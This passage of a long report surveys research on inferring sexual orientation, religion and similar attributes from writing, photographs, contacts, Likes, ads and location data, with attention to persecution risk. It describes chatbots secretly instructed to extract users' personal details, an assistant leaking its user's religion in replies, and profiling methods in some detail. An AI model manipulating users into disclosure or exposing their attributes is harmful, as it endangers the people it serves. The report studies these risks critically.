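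AutoProfiler's output includes sexual orientation, in a category called "Secrets" that also holds past traumas. The study shows that an agent will record orientation when it finds signs of it, but not how often the agent is right, because the researchers did not report accuracy for orientation separately.

Some models can infer personal attributes from only a username. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the X handles of 1,384 people who had answered a survey in 2018, and asked for their age group, gender, social class and politics. Both models were more than 50% accurate on every attribute, except for one model on politics. However, always choosing the middle category for age, class and politics would probably have scored well too, because one age group ran from 25 to 64 and the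 researchers had merged the three middle bands of class and of politics into one each. In a smaller trial with dummy accounts, the models gave answers even for accounts that X had suspended, where only a name and a picture remained visible.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from a named person to facts about them. Its agent starts with a full name and an affiliation, such as a university, and searches the public web. It built profiles with more than 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes and for less than $3. That figure covers facts of every kind, including email addresses that anyone could look up, so it doesn't measure how well the agent infers hidden attributes. But the method would suit an authority that already has a list of names, since it wouldn't need to find out who is behind a pseudonym.

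### Conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots things they would not post on a forum, and the company that runs the chatbot keeps the text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Unlike the Reddit labels, theirs came from the participants, who stated their age, gender and country in a survey. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves outright and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Llama reached an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

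The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical topics as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. As a result, it classified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It did not identify any user aged 45 or over. A model that inferred sexual orientation or religion in the same way would flag people who fit its stereotype of the group, whether or not they belonged to it.

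In a rare test on real people, the study's model inferred religion for 212 of the Indian participants with an F1 of 0.71 from ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. The 0.71 may be no better than answering "Hindu" every time. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and in a group with that composition, that answer would also score about 0.71 if the score weights each religion by its size, as the study's main results do. Zaman and Garimella also had caste data but left it out of the experiments because they feared legitimizing automated caste profiling.

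A chatbot's operator can secretly instruct it to draw out personal information that users don't volunteer. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One posed as a friendly conversation partner while trying to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. The other played 20 invented users and was instructed not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the first copy's first guess was right 59% of the time. It chose each question to test its earlier inferences, which isn't possible when working only from existing posts.

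In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 participants to chatbots that differed only in the underlying open model and the operator's instructions. Some bots behaved normally. The hostile ones asked for personal details outright, gave useful answers before asking, or responded with empathy and stories about other people's experiences. More than 90% of the people who talked to a hostile bot disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of those who received an ordinary form.

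The blunter bots collected the most personal information, but users found them intrusive and often lied. The empathetic bots collected less, though still much more than a normal bot, and users trusted them about as much as the normal one. Of the 40 participants whose false answers the researchers could confirm, 33 had talked to a blunter bot and four to an empathetic one. Most participants lived in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or the United States, and they shared their age and hobbies far more readily than their health or income. Someone who risks prison would presumably be more careful, but *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), a paper on AI and queer communities, points out that authorities in many countries hostile to queer people already use dating apps to entrap them. A chatbot could hold thousands of these conversations at a time, while an officer can hold only a few.

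An assistant can also reveal its own user's sensitive attributes in the messages it writes for them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) tested five current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Each model received notes about an invented user, including three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as Judaism or Islam. It then replied on the user's behalf to a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. Another model read only the reply and guessed the attribute. The study excluded tasks that a model could not do properly without acting on the sensitive records.

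When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute. Yet the reader's top guess was right at least once in a set of five replies 21 percentage points more often when the notes included the sensitive records than when they didn't. Across the five models, this difference ranged from 13 to 33 points. A request to be back before sundown on Friday can suggest that the user is Jewish, and a request for a quiet place to pray that the user is Muslim. Other cues are hardly indirect, such as a request for a halal meal, which counted as discreet as long as the reply avoided words like "Muslim". The averages cover ten attributes, six of them medical, so they are only a rough guide to how often replies reveal religion.

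### People who hide the attribute

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were not hiding. The voters had declared their race to the state, the academics tweeted under their own names, and the ChatGPT users were paid to share their histories. Most of the writing is in English, and much of it comes from Britain and North America. The study in Nigeria and Pakistan is an exception. Both countries punish some of the attributes at issue, but the model in that study had to infer only age, gender and country. None of these studies reports how accurately sexual orientation can be inferred.

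How far the results carry over depends on the attribute. A person can rarely hide a name, so the figures for ethnicity and sect should hold up fairly well wherever names differ between groups. A name doesn't reveal apostasy, though, because someone who leaves Islam usually keeps the Muslim name they grew up with. To find apostates or gay men, a model would have to rely on what they write. A gay man who has spent years avoiding certain words, and perhaps mentions a wife, leaves fewer cues than the openly gay men whose writing the model was trained on. Recall would be lower than in tests on people who write freely, but the model could still mislabel straight men whose writing resembles that of openly gay men.

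Researchers cannot easily test how well AI infers a sensitive attribute from the writing of people who hide it. They would need writing samples from these people and proof that each of them has the attribute, and that dataset would itself be a list of people at risk of persecution.

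## Inferring attributes from faces and photographs

An accuracy figure exists for inferring sexual orientation from photographs, and researchers have argued since 2017 about what it means. The studies of writing give no such figure.

A photograph can reveal a person's sensitive attributes through the face, presentation or context. If a man posts a holiday picture of himself, the face means his bone structure and the size and position of his eyes, nose and mouth, which he can't easily change. Presentation includes his beard, his glasses, his smile and the angle at which he held the phone. Context is everything else in the picture, such as a cross on a chain, a bar with a rainbow sticker on its door, or the man standing next to him.

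Religion shows mostly in context, such as a headscarf or a place of worship. Ethnic groups sometimes differ in average facial appearance, and camera makers have sold software that labels faces by ethnicity. Researchers disagree about whether the face itself reveals anything useful about sexual orientation.

### Wang and Kosinski's experiment

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photographs from a US dating site for a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They started with 130,741 public pictures, according to the broadcaster KQED, and kept those that showed a single face, large and clear enough to analyse. That left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, all white, split evenly between men and women and between gay and straight.

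Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing neural network trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. The network turns a face into a long list of numbers. The researchers shortened this list, then used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to weight each number and combine them to estimate the probability that the person is gay.

From one photograph per person, the model reached an AUC (the share of gay-straight pairs it ranks correctly) of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs per person the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who saw the same kind of pictures managed 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. (In a real population, where most people are straight, a model this good would still flag many straight people.)

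A second model used only the shape of the face, measured as distances between points along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. With five photographs, it reached 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. Even the outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63.

Wang and Kosinski also averaged the faces that the model rated most likely to be gay or straight. The average gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight man, while the average lesbian had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average straight woman. The researchers linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, according to which men are more likely to be gay if they received too little androgen (male hormone) before birth, and women if they received too much. Androgens also shape the face, so the theory predicts that gay people's faces will be slightly less typical of their sex.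 Wang and Kosinski also suggested hormonal explanations for the gay men's fainter beards and lighter skin.

### The case for presentation

Two LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the study "junk science". Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and the Princeton psychologist Todorov criticised it in more detail in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman in Wang and Kosinski's pictures seemed to wear eyeshadow and the average lesbian did not, and that the average gay man wore glasses. So they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about such habits, along with questions about gender and orientation.

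The answers matched the pictures. Straight women wore more make-up, and gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often. Eyesight did not seem to be the reason, since gay people were also more likely to say they liked how they looked in glasses. Straight men were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and 75% more likely among those under 31, the most common ages on dating sites. But men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as straight men, which fashion explains more easily than hormones before birth. Straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, which may explain their darker skin in the pictures.

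The critics then tried to predict orientation from the questionnaire alone. In each pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, they guessed that the lesbian was the one who did not wear eyeshadow, and tossed a coin if both or neither wore it. This method was right 63% of the time. Adding six questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised accuracy to about 70%, close to the 71% that Wang and Kosinski's model achieved from a photograph. Height, a physical trait that differs slightly on average between lesbians and straight women, gave 51% accuracy, barely better than chance.

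This shows that presentation could explain the result for women, but it doesn't establish that it does, because the survey collected habits and not pictures. The critics also give no comparable figure for men, and Wang and Kosinski's 81% for men would have been harder to reach with a few questions.

Glasses and eyeshadow cannot explain how a model could infer sexual orientation from face shape alone. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that camera angle might. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. They suggest that straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women high, while gay men and lesbians take the picture from directly in front. In the averaged pictures, the nostrils are more visible in the straight man than in the gay man, and more visible in the lesbian than in the straight woman, which fits this explanation.

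The VGG-Face network is supposed to ignore the angle of the head, but does so imperfectly. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on the network's output and could pick out the faces turned to the right in 576 test images without error. He could also tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time.

### Leuner's replication

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from dating sites in many countries. Most of the people were white or Asian, and all were between 18 and 35. Besides the two original models, Leuner built one that received each face as a five-by-five grid of coloured pixels, with no recognisable eyes, nose or jaw.

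| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, one photo | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski, five photos | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Wang and Kosinski, face shape only, five photos | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Leuner, one photo | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, three photos | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Leuner, face shape only, one photo | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares, one photo | 0.63 | 0.72 |

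Results from a new sample support Wang and Kosinski's basic finding that a standard tool can extract information about sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. They also suggest that facial hair and glasses do not fully explain the finding. When Leuner balanced the sample so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, the AUC for men fell only slightly, to 0.67. Balancing the sample for glasses also gave an AUC of 0.67.

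Their critics can point to the model given only 25 squares, which did as well without the shape of the face as another model did with only the shape. It must have used colour and brightness, which depend on make-up, lighting and the phone as well as on skin. The shape results also fit poorly with a single biological cause. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's. The original models did better on men and Leuner's on women, which Leuner thinks may be due to some straight transgender women in the new sample.

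In Leuner's tests of the camera-angle theory, head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, at most 0.16. This is weak evidence against the theory, because Leuner had already discarded every picture with the head tilted up or down by more than ten degrees, which left few of the low and high selfies that the theory is about. Leuner also tested the models on self-portraits by the three critics. Each critic had posed twice, styled to look stereotypically straight in one picture and stereotypically gay in the other. All three models gave each person the same label both times, but the test used only six photographs.

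The new data has a bigger problem. The general dating site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for lesbians. More than 90% of the gay photographs downloaded came from these two sites, while every straight photograph came from the general one. A model could therefore have learned to recognise how each site compresses or resizes its images. Leuner mentions this possibility for the blurred pictures, but it applies to the full-detail photographs too. Wang and Kosinski's original sample doesn't have this flaw because it came from a single site.

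### Kosinski's replies

In *Author Note*, a set of answers to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently. They maintain that the faces also differ in shape, and that VGG-Face relies mainly on stable features because it was trained to recognise people across different photographs. White's results suggest that VGG-Face isolates those features less reliably than they assume.

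They reject the objection that dating photographs are unusually revealing. They say that their model did about as well on Facebook pictures, and that human judges did no better on their sample than other judges had done on standardised laboratory photographs. The critics reply that people choose their own Facebook pictures too. They cite an earlier study in which people identified gay men from Facebook photographs with 58% accuracy, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

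Kosinski and Wang consider their strongest argument to be that the differences match what prenatal hormone theory predicts. The match supports them only if the differences are in bone structure. If low camera angles had made the straight men's jaws look larger, the averaged faces would have come out the same without any effect of prenatal hormones.

The hormonal explanation also exposed Wang and Kosinski to the charge of reviving physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face. Datta and colleagues trace the practice from antiquity to Cesare Lombroso, who claimed he could recognise criminals by their features in the nineteenth century, and then to the Nazis, who measured skulls and noses to sort people by race. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that the idea of gay men having feminine faces resembles "sexual inversion", a discredited theory from Lombroso's time. Kosinski invited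 the comparison by predicting that algorithms would soon measure intelligence and criminal tendencies from faces too.

Kosinski has answered the charge of physiognomy in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The *Author Note* concedes that physiognomy rested on superstition and racist theories, but says modern science supports its main claim, that the face displays character to some extent. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), Kosinski instead said that "we're not really talking about faces here", because facial images also contain self-presentation, image quality and the position of the head. The second answer is the better defence, but it removes most of the basis for the hormonal explanation.

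The critics' explanation may now be the stronger one. *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), published in the same journal as the original study, names presentation in its title as the source of the exposure. Kosinski and Wang list it as a successful replication, and they are right to do so as far as privacy is concerned. They argue that even if grooming and fashion explain everything, the threat to gay people is not necessarily smaller.

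### Why the cause matters for defence

If the signal is in bone structure, a gay man can do nothing about it, and any clear photograph of his face is enough. Most governments already hold one of nearly every adult, taken for a passport or identity card with a neutral expression and the camera level. If the signal is in presentation, those photographs should reveal much less, because the rules for taking them remove most of it. Neither Wang and Kosinski nor Leuner tested identity photographs. The closest evidence is several studies, cited by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in which human judges did no better than chance once researchers had controlled pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. A machine might still do better under those conditions, so this evidence is reassuring but not conclusive.

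Presentation is easier to change than the shape of a jaw, but it is still not easy. Kosinski and Wang point out that people make many of these choices unconsciously, and that removing the signs could mean changing how one lives. When the three critics deliberately changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle, Leuner's models did not change any of their labels. Changing one's presentation also leaves old pictures online.

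The cause also affects who is harmed by mistake. A model that relies on presentation will flag a straight man who wears glasses, works indoors and takes selfies from straight ahead, and will tend to miss a gay man who has learned to look like his straight neighbours. As in the studies of writing, the people in these samples were not hiding their orientation, at least on the site, so the results probably overstate how well such a model would work where men do hide it.

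### Models that read the whole picture

Wang and Kosinski's model used only a cropped face. A vision-language model (VLM) can use the whole photograph, and it has learned from text what many of the things in it mean.

Datta and colleagues saw this when they asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make AI-generated faces look gay or straight. In a pilot, the models sometimes added a romantic partner or a rainbow pin. Even after the researchers forbade extra people and symbols, classifiers could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy. They could not tell apart two batches made with the same instruction. Skin and hair contributed most, and hair alone accounted for nearly half of the weight in female faces. Because the faces were not of real people, the classifiers were detecting the image models' stereotypes of how gay people look. Both models nearly always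 decline to judge orientation from a photograph, but another model with the same stereotypes might do it.

No comparable study measures how accurately VLMs infer orientation or religion from real pictures. Benchmarks for less dangerous attributes give some idea of what the models can do with context. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. Several VLMs and 60 human judges tried to infer seven facts about whoever made each video, and both could answer "unknown". The table shows the results for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba that were given the full videos, with the share of cases in which the model gave no answer in brackets.

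| Attribute | Human judges | Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67% | 79% (26%) | 88% (57%) |
| Age group | 56% | 50% (19%) | 53% (57%) |
| Education | 38% | 36% (29%) | 32% (74%) |
| Marital status | 48% | 67% (63%) | 88% (90%) |
| Income | 23% | 18% (26%) | 16% (86%) |
| Location | 31% | 37% (26%) | 45% (70%) |
| Occupation | 30% | 35% (24%) | 46% (70%) |

For every attribute, the best model beat the human judges, so Zhang and colleagues describe the models as superhuman. But the comparison is unfair because the models could decline hard questions, while the judges answered nearly every question except the one about location. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right about occupation in 77% of the cases it answered, but it answered only 3.5% of them. Qwen-VL-Max, which declined less often, did worse than people on age, education and income. Still, a model that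 rarely answers but is usually right might be useful to a police force with millions of videos.

Asking a model to play a role and reason step by step also raised its accuracy, from 32% to 45% on occupation and from 36% to 46% on location. Average accuracy was 12% for videos in which a person was rarely or never visible and reached 39% for those with people in view for longer. Staying out of view therefore offers partial protection. One model inferred that a video's maker was a woman from slow, low shots of stone railings and reflections in water, a style it associated more with women, and that she was single because no companion or relative appeared.

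Such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers masked the objects that models named as evidence and ran the inference again. For gender, the stated reasons matched well with what changed the answer, but for other attributes the match was weak. Mobile phones lowered accuracy even when a model cited them as important. Anyone accused because of such an inference would have trouble contesting it by disputing the model's stated reasons.

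Adding images to text can also help a model infer personal attributes. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on a synthetic benchmark, with text alone and then with images added. The average score rose from 18.5 to 92.9 for sex and from 7.2 to 44.0 for age, but no model scored above 6 for income. Random guessing would get sex right about half the time, so the text-only score of 18.5 suggests that models often gave no usable answer. Sex is also usually obvious from a photograph, so the increase is weak evidence of subtle inference.

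A model that reads context can also report attributes that are not there. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, asked three small open models whether each of 67 private attributes was present in 8,000 photographs. The models rarely missed an attribute that human annotators had marked, but they often reported ones that the annotators had not. For each of five attributes, the researchers checked 50 of these disagreements by hand. For age group, the models were right in 64% of them, because the annotators had overlooked something. For gender, they were right in only 18%, and many of the "people" they had found were statues, drawings or dolls.

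Ethnicity seems to be an exception to this over-reporting. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people at judging which of 22 kinds of private information someone could infer from a picture. The models reported most kinds more often than people did, but race or ethnicity about 25% less often. The comparison used only 65 images, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other about race and ethnicity. It is unclear whether the models failed to see the signs or had learned not to mention them.

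### Combining several photographs

One picture may show very little about a person, but few people have only one online. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, tests whether models can connect pictures of the same person. The researchers invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each. The images contained identifiers, such as a face, a fingerprint or a name, and private facts, such as an address or a journey. The full benchmark covers 36 kinds of private information, including health and personal relationships, and the researchers tested more than 50 models on it in English and Chinese.

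Some tasks required reading only a single image. In others, a model had to decide whether two images showed the same person, match a known fact to the right individual, or link a face to a place and that place to an identity. According to Sun and colleagues, 60% of widely used models could do such linking, with accuracy of up to 80%. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, an open model, averaged 0.87 on the linking tasks. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so a model can score low because it declined rather than because it couldn't make the connection.

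The test is easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers invented the people and made sure that the links existed. A real collection would contain strangers who look alike, wrong captions and pictures unconnected to anyone. But the benchmark tests whether a model can infer the attribute and find the name together, which a persecutor would otherwise have to do separately. A man might post a photograph from a gay bar under a pseudonym and keep a plain portrait on his employer's website. Neither picture reveals much about him on its own, but a model that recognises his face in both can attach his name to the bar photograph.

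## Inferring attributes from contacts, purchases, apps and movements

A man who writes nothing online and stays out of photographs still has friends, buys things, carries a phone and goes places. Companies routinely record much of this, and he never gets to check the record of his phone's movements the way he could check a post before publishing it.

### Friends

A person's friends are informative because people tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. In 2007 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, began a class project to guess men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. According to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009), they started with men in the MIT network who stated their orientation: 1,544 straight, 33 gay and 21 bisexual. Marcus (2009) reports in *'Too much information'*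 that the percentage of friends who were gay men was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men. The students fitted a logistic regression to this percentage and ran it on 947 men who had not stated an orientation. They happened to know that ten of these men were gay, and the program labelled all ten correctly. It did worse on women and on bisexual people.

Ten men is a very small sample, and it only measures recall. Precision is unknown because nobody established how many of the other men the program labelled gay were straight. At least two classmates knew the ten were gay, so these men probably had more openly gay friends than a man who has told nobody. Still, hiding their friend lists from outsiders would not have protected them, because the students belonged to the MIT network and could see the lists anyway.

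Friends of friends can reveal a person's attributes even when friends don't, according to research by Johan Ugander reported in Stanford News (2018). This is because some people strongly prefer one kind of friend. If most of a straight woman's male friends are gay, another man on her friend list is more likely to be gay too, even though she isn't.

### Likes and purchases

Facebook Likes reveal attributes through many weak correlations. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. They built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a volunteer had clicked. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing such a table, to replace the columns with 100 components (30 when predicting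 sexual orientation), each summarising Likes that tend to occur together. Finally, they used regression models to weight the components and predict each attribute.

The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.82 for Christians from Muslims, and 0.75 for lesbians from straight women. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay". The model relied mostly on popular pages that are only moderately indicative of being gay, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives".

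Weak clues can add up. In the sample, 4.3% of the men were gay, odds of about 1 to 22. Suppose five pages are each twice as popular with gay men as with straight men. Liking one of them doubles the odds and raises the probability to about 8%. If the five Likes were independent, a man who had clicked all of them would have odds of 32 to 22, a probability of 59%. Real Likes overlap (fans of one musical tend to like others), so each further one adds less. Kosinski and colleagues saw diminishing returns when they predicted age and gender from growing numbers of Likes, though even a single Like helped a little.

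As in the studies of faces, the gay users were open about their orientation, which they had indicated in the "Interested in" field on their own profiles. The religion test included only people who said they were Christian or Muslim, so it doesn't measure how well Likes could be used to identify someone who has quietly left Islam.

Kosinski and colleagues expected purchases, searches and browsing histories to work in much the same way, though they did not test them. They cite a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. In some families, such offers could put an unmarried woman in serious danger.

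### People who never signed up

Staying off social networks is only a partial defence. When members upload their phone contacts, the company running the network also learns whom non-members know. It could use these links to build a shadow profile, a set of guesses about someone who has no account.

Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tested this on 3.4 million profiles, mostly American, from Friendster, an early social network whose public pages the Internet Archive had saved. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could pick a date, treat everyone who joined later as a non-member, and predict each one's sexual orientation from friends who had already joined.

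Predictions for non-members improved as the network grew, but remained weak. In one setting, the model correctly sorted 52% of non-members with at least one friend in the network into six categories combining gender and orientation. Straight men made up 47% of the people with a stated orientation, so answering "straight man" every time might have done nearly as well. The model identified only 9% of gay men when about a tenth of their friends in the network were gay men, and the rate rose clearly once that share passed a fifth. The network's growth made no measurable difference to predictions for lesbians.

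Sarigol and colleagues also measured how much members who disclosed their orientation exposed those who didn't. They scored their predictions of orientation with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the truth and 1 for perfect agreement. They then fitted a straight line to kappa against the share of members who stated their orientation, and called its slope the "privacy leak factor". It was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men, so other members' disclosures exposed silent gay men far more than silent straight men.

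Garcia (2017) found in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* that a network's size and its members' willingness to upload contacts multiply each other's effect on the evidence it has about non-members. If 20% of a non-member's 50 friends join and half of those upload their contacts, the network gets five links to that person. If 40% join and all of them upload, it gets 20. Doubling both figures quadruples the evidence, and the non-member controls neither. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports Garcia's caution that the result does not show that platforms build profiles of non-members.

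Contact data can also reveal relationships and rough locations. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, deduced a substantial proportion of the relationships between pairs of non-members from what members had shared. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* estimated where users live from their contacts, with a median error of 72 km at best, which is accurate enough to guess a region but not to find a house.

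### Advertising and recommendation systems

A platform can infer sensitive attributes without anyone there intending it. *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compares four systems on the social network X, from the most deliberate profiling to the least.

An advertiser on X can enter keywords and exclude everyone who has posted them or interacted with a post containing them. *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (Bouchaud, 2025) found 63 advertisements from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, shown 62.7 million times in France, whose excluded keywords included #gay, #lesbian and #Jewish. Saudi Arabia can punish same-sex acts with death, but the fund probably had a more ordinary reason for these exclusions. Its list of 708 terms shared some odd entries with the computer maker Dell's French list, including #teamlesbian and the cholesterol drug atorvastatin,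 so both may well come from a stock list for keeping advertisements away from awkward subjects. Excluding people also doesn't give an advertiser their names. But X can evidently sort its users by such keywords on request, although its own policy forbids advertisers to target sensitive categories.

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts, has to estimate political views to work. It publishes a note only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful, and it works out those viewpoints from how each person rated earlier notes. A left-right scale emerged without being programmed in, because it best predicted the ratings, and it matched conventional survey scales across 13 countries.

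X's system for recommending accounts to follow represents each user as a list of numbers, which it learns from behaviour such as whom people follow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a particular weighted combination of these numbers tracked users' political positions from left to right, though X's engineers apparently did not ask for political profiling. Politics affects whom people follow, so a model that learns to predict follows well will tend to learn about users' politics too.

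The fourth system is conversational AI. Language models such as GPT-5 infer a user's gender from details like the sport they practise, and these guesses can change the career advice the models give. The company behind Grok, X's chatbot, chose to have its "romance" persona solicit sensitive information, with written instructions to find out the user's sexual orientation.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's recommender result concerns politics, and they do not report a comparable test for religion or sexual orientation. The results on Likes suggest that a system trained on similar behaviour could encode both attributes. To extract either one, someone would need access to the system's internal numbers and a set of users for whom they already knew that attribute. A platform has the internal numbers and often has such a set of users, and a government might compel it to hand over both.

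Outsiders can exploit some of a platform's inferences about a person by watching which advertisements it shows them. Meta removed sexual orientation, religion and politics from its detailed targeting options in 2022, but its delivery system still learns which users respond to which advertisements. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 435,000 advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook over two years. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, described each advertisement, guessed the viewer's attributes from all the advertisements in one browsing session, then combined its notes from many sessions into a profile.

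The model did better than guesses based on census figures and at least as well as human judges, at 1/223 of their cost and 52 times their speed. A single session could be enough to build a useful profile. An ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect the advertisements because it already has permission to read the page. The study covered age, gender, income, education, employment and party preference, but did not test whether advertisements expose a person's religion or sexual orientation.

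### Places

A location history can reveal an attribute because some places serve mainly one group, such as a mosque, a gay bar or an HIV clinic. The inference depends heavily on how often and when someone visits. In StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn*, the privacy lawyer Sara Geoghegan gives the example of a dialysis centre. One visit could mean a car broke down there, but three three-hour visits a week suggest kidney disease. Similarly, a tourist might enter a mosque once, while someone who comes every Friday at midday is probably there to pray.

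Guesses about sexual orientation based on location can also be wrong. A phone that is at a gay bar forty hours a week probably belongs to a bartender, and one that is there every night until morning may belong to someone who lives upstairs. Very few studies have measured how often such guesses are wrong. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 review, found only seven studies on inferring sexual orientation, and only one of them used location data (check-ins on the Chinese network Sina Weibo).

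Data brokers, companies that buy and resell personal data, are a major source of location histories. Some pay app makers to include software that reports the phone's position. Others collect data from automated auctions for advertising space, in which an app sends details about the phone to many potential bidders. A typical record contains an advertising identifier (a code that the phone gives to apps), a position, a time and often the name of the app. It doesn't include the owner's name, but the place where a phone is kept overnight is usually the owner's home.

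Governments also buy data from brokers. StateScoop reports that the US Department of Homeland Security obtained airline data through a broker for use in deportations.

### The priest and the prayer app

In July 2021 Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, just before the Catholic news site The Pillar published an article about him. The Pillar had obtained commercial records of signals from Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. The records contained no names, so The Pillar's reporters looked for a phone that appeared at the bishops' conference offices, at Burrill's staff residence and at addresses connected with his family. They found one that had sent Grindr signals almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and had also been at gay bars.

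The app itself implied his orientation, so the reporters hardly had to infer it, and the bars only added support. Most of the effort went into re-identification, which relied on ordinary addresses that had nothing to do with being gay. The reporters also started with a suspect, which is easier than putting a name to every phone in a file. But the method can cover more people. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that a Catholic group in Denver had spent millions of dollars on app data that identified priests who used gay dating apps, and had shared the findings with bishops.

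Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, uses the phone's location to calculate prayer times and the direction of Mecca. In November 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that the app was also sending locations to X-Mode, a data broker whose customers included US defence contractors and, through them, the military. Muslim Pro denied selling data to the military and said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

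Here the app's name implied the attribute even more plainly. A buyer who knew the source of a record could guess the owner's religion without studying which mosque the phone visited. The guess would usually be right, though a curious neighbour or a convert's worried parent might also install the app, and someone who had lost their faith might still have it installed. There is no public evidence that the military used these records to select people by religion, or that anyone was harmed through them.

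In January 2025, hackers released a sample of files from the location broker Gravy Analytics. 404 Media and Wired reported that the apps listed in the files included Grindr and Muslim prayer apps. Grindr said that it had never worked with Gravy. Much of the data seemed to come from advertising auctions. If so, a broker could obtain users' locations even if the app maker kept a promise not to sell them.

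## From uncertain guesses to a list of names

A classifier usually gives each person a score, such as an estimated probability of being gay. To turn the scores into a list, someone has to choose a cut-off and list everyone above it. With a low cut-off, the list includes most of the people who have the attribute and a great many who don't. A high cut-off gives a shorter list that is more often right but misses most of the people who have the attribute.

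### Precision and the base rate

Precision at a given cut-off depends on the base rate (p), recall (α), and the chance that the classifier correctly rules out someone who doesn't have the attribute (β). This notation is from *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018), a critique of research on judging sexual orientation from appearance.

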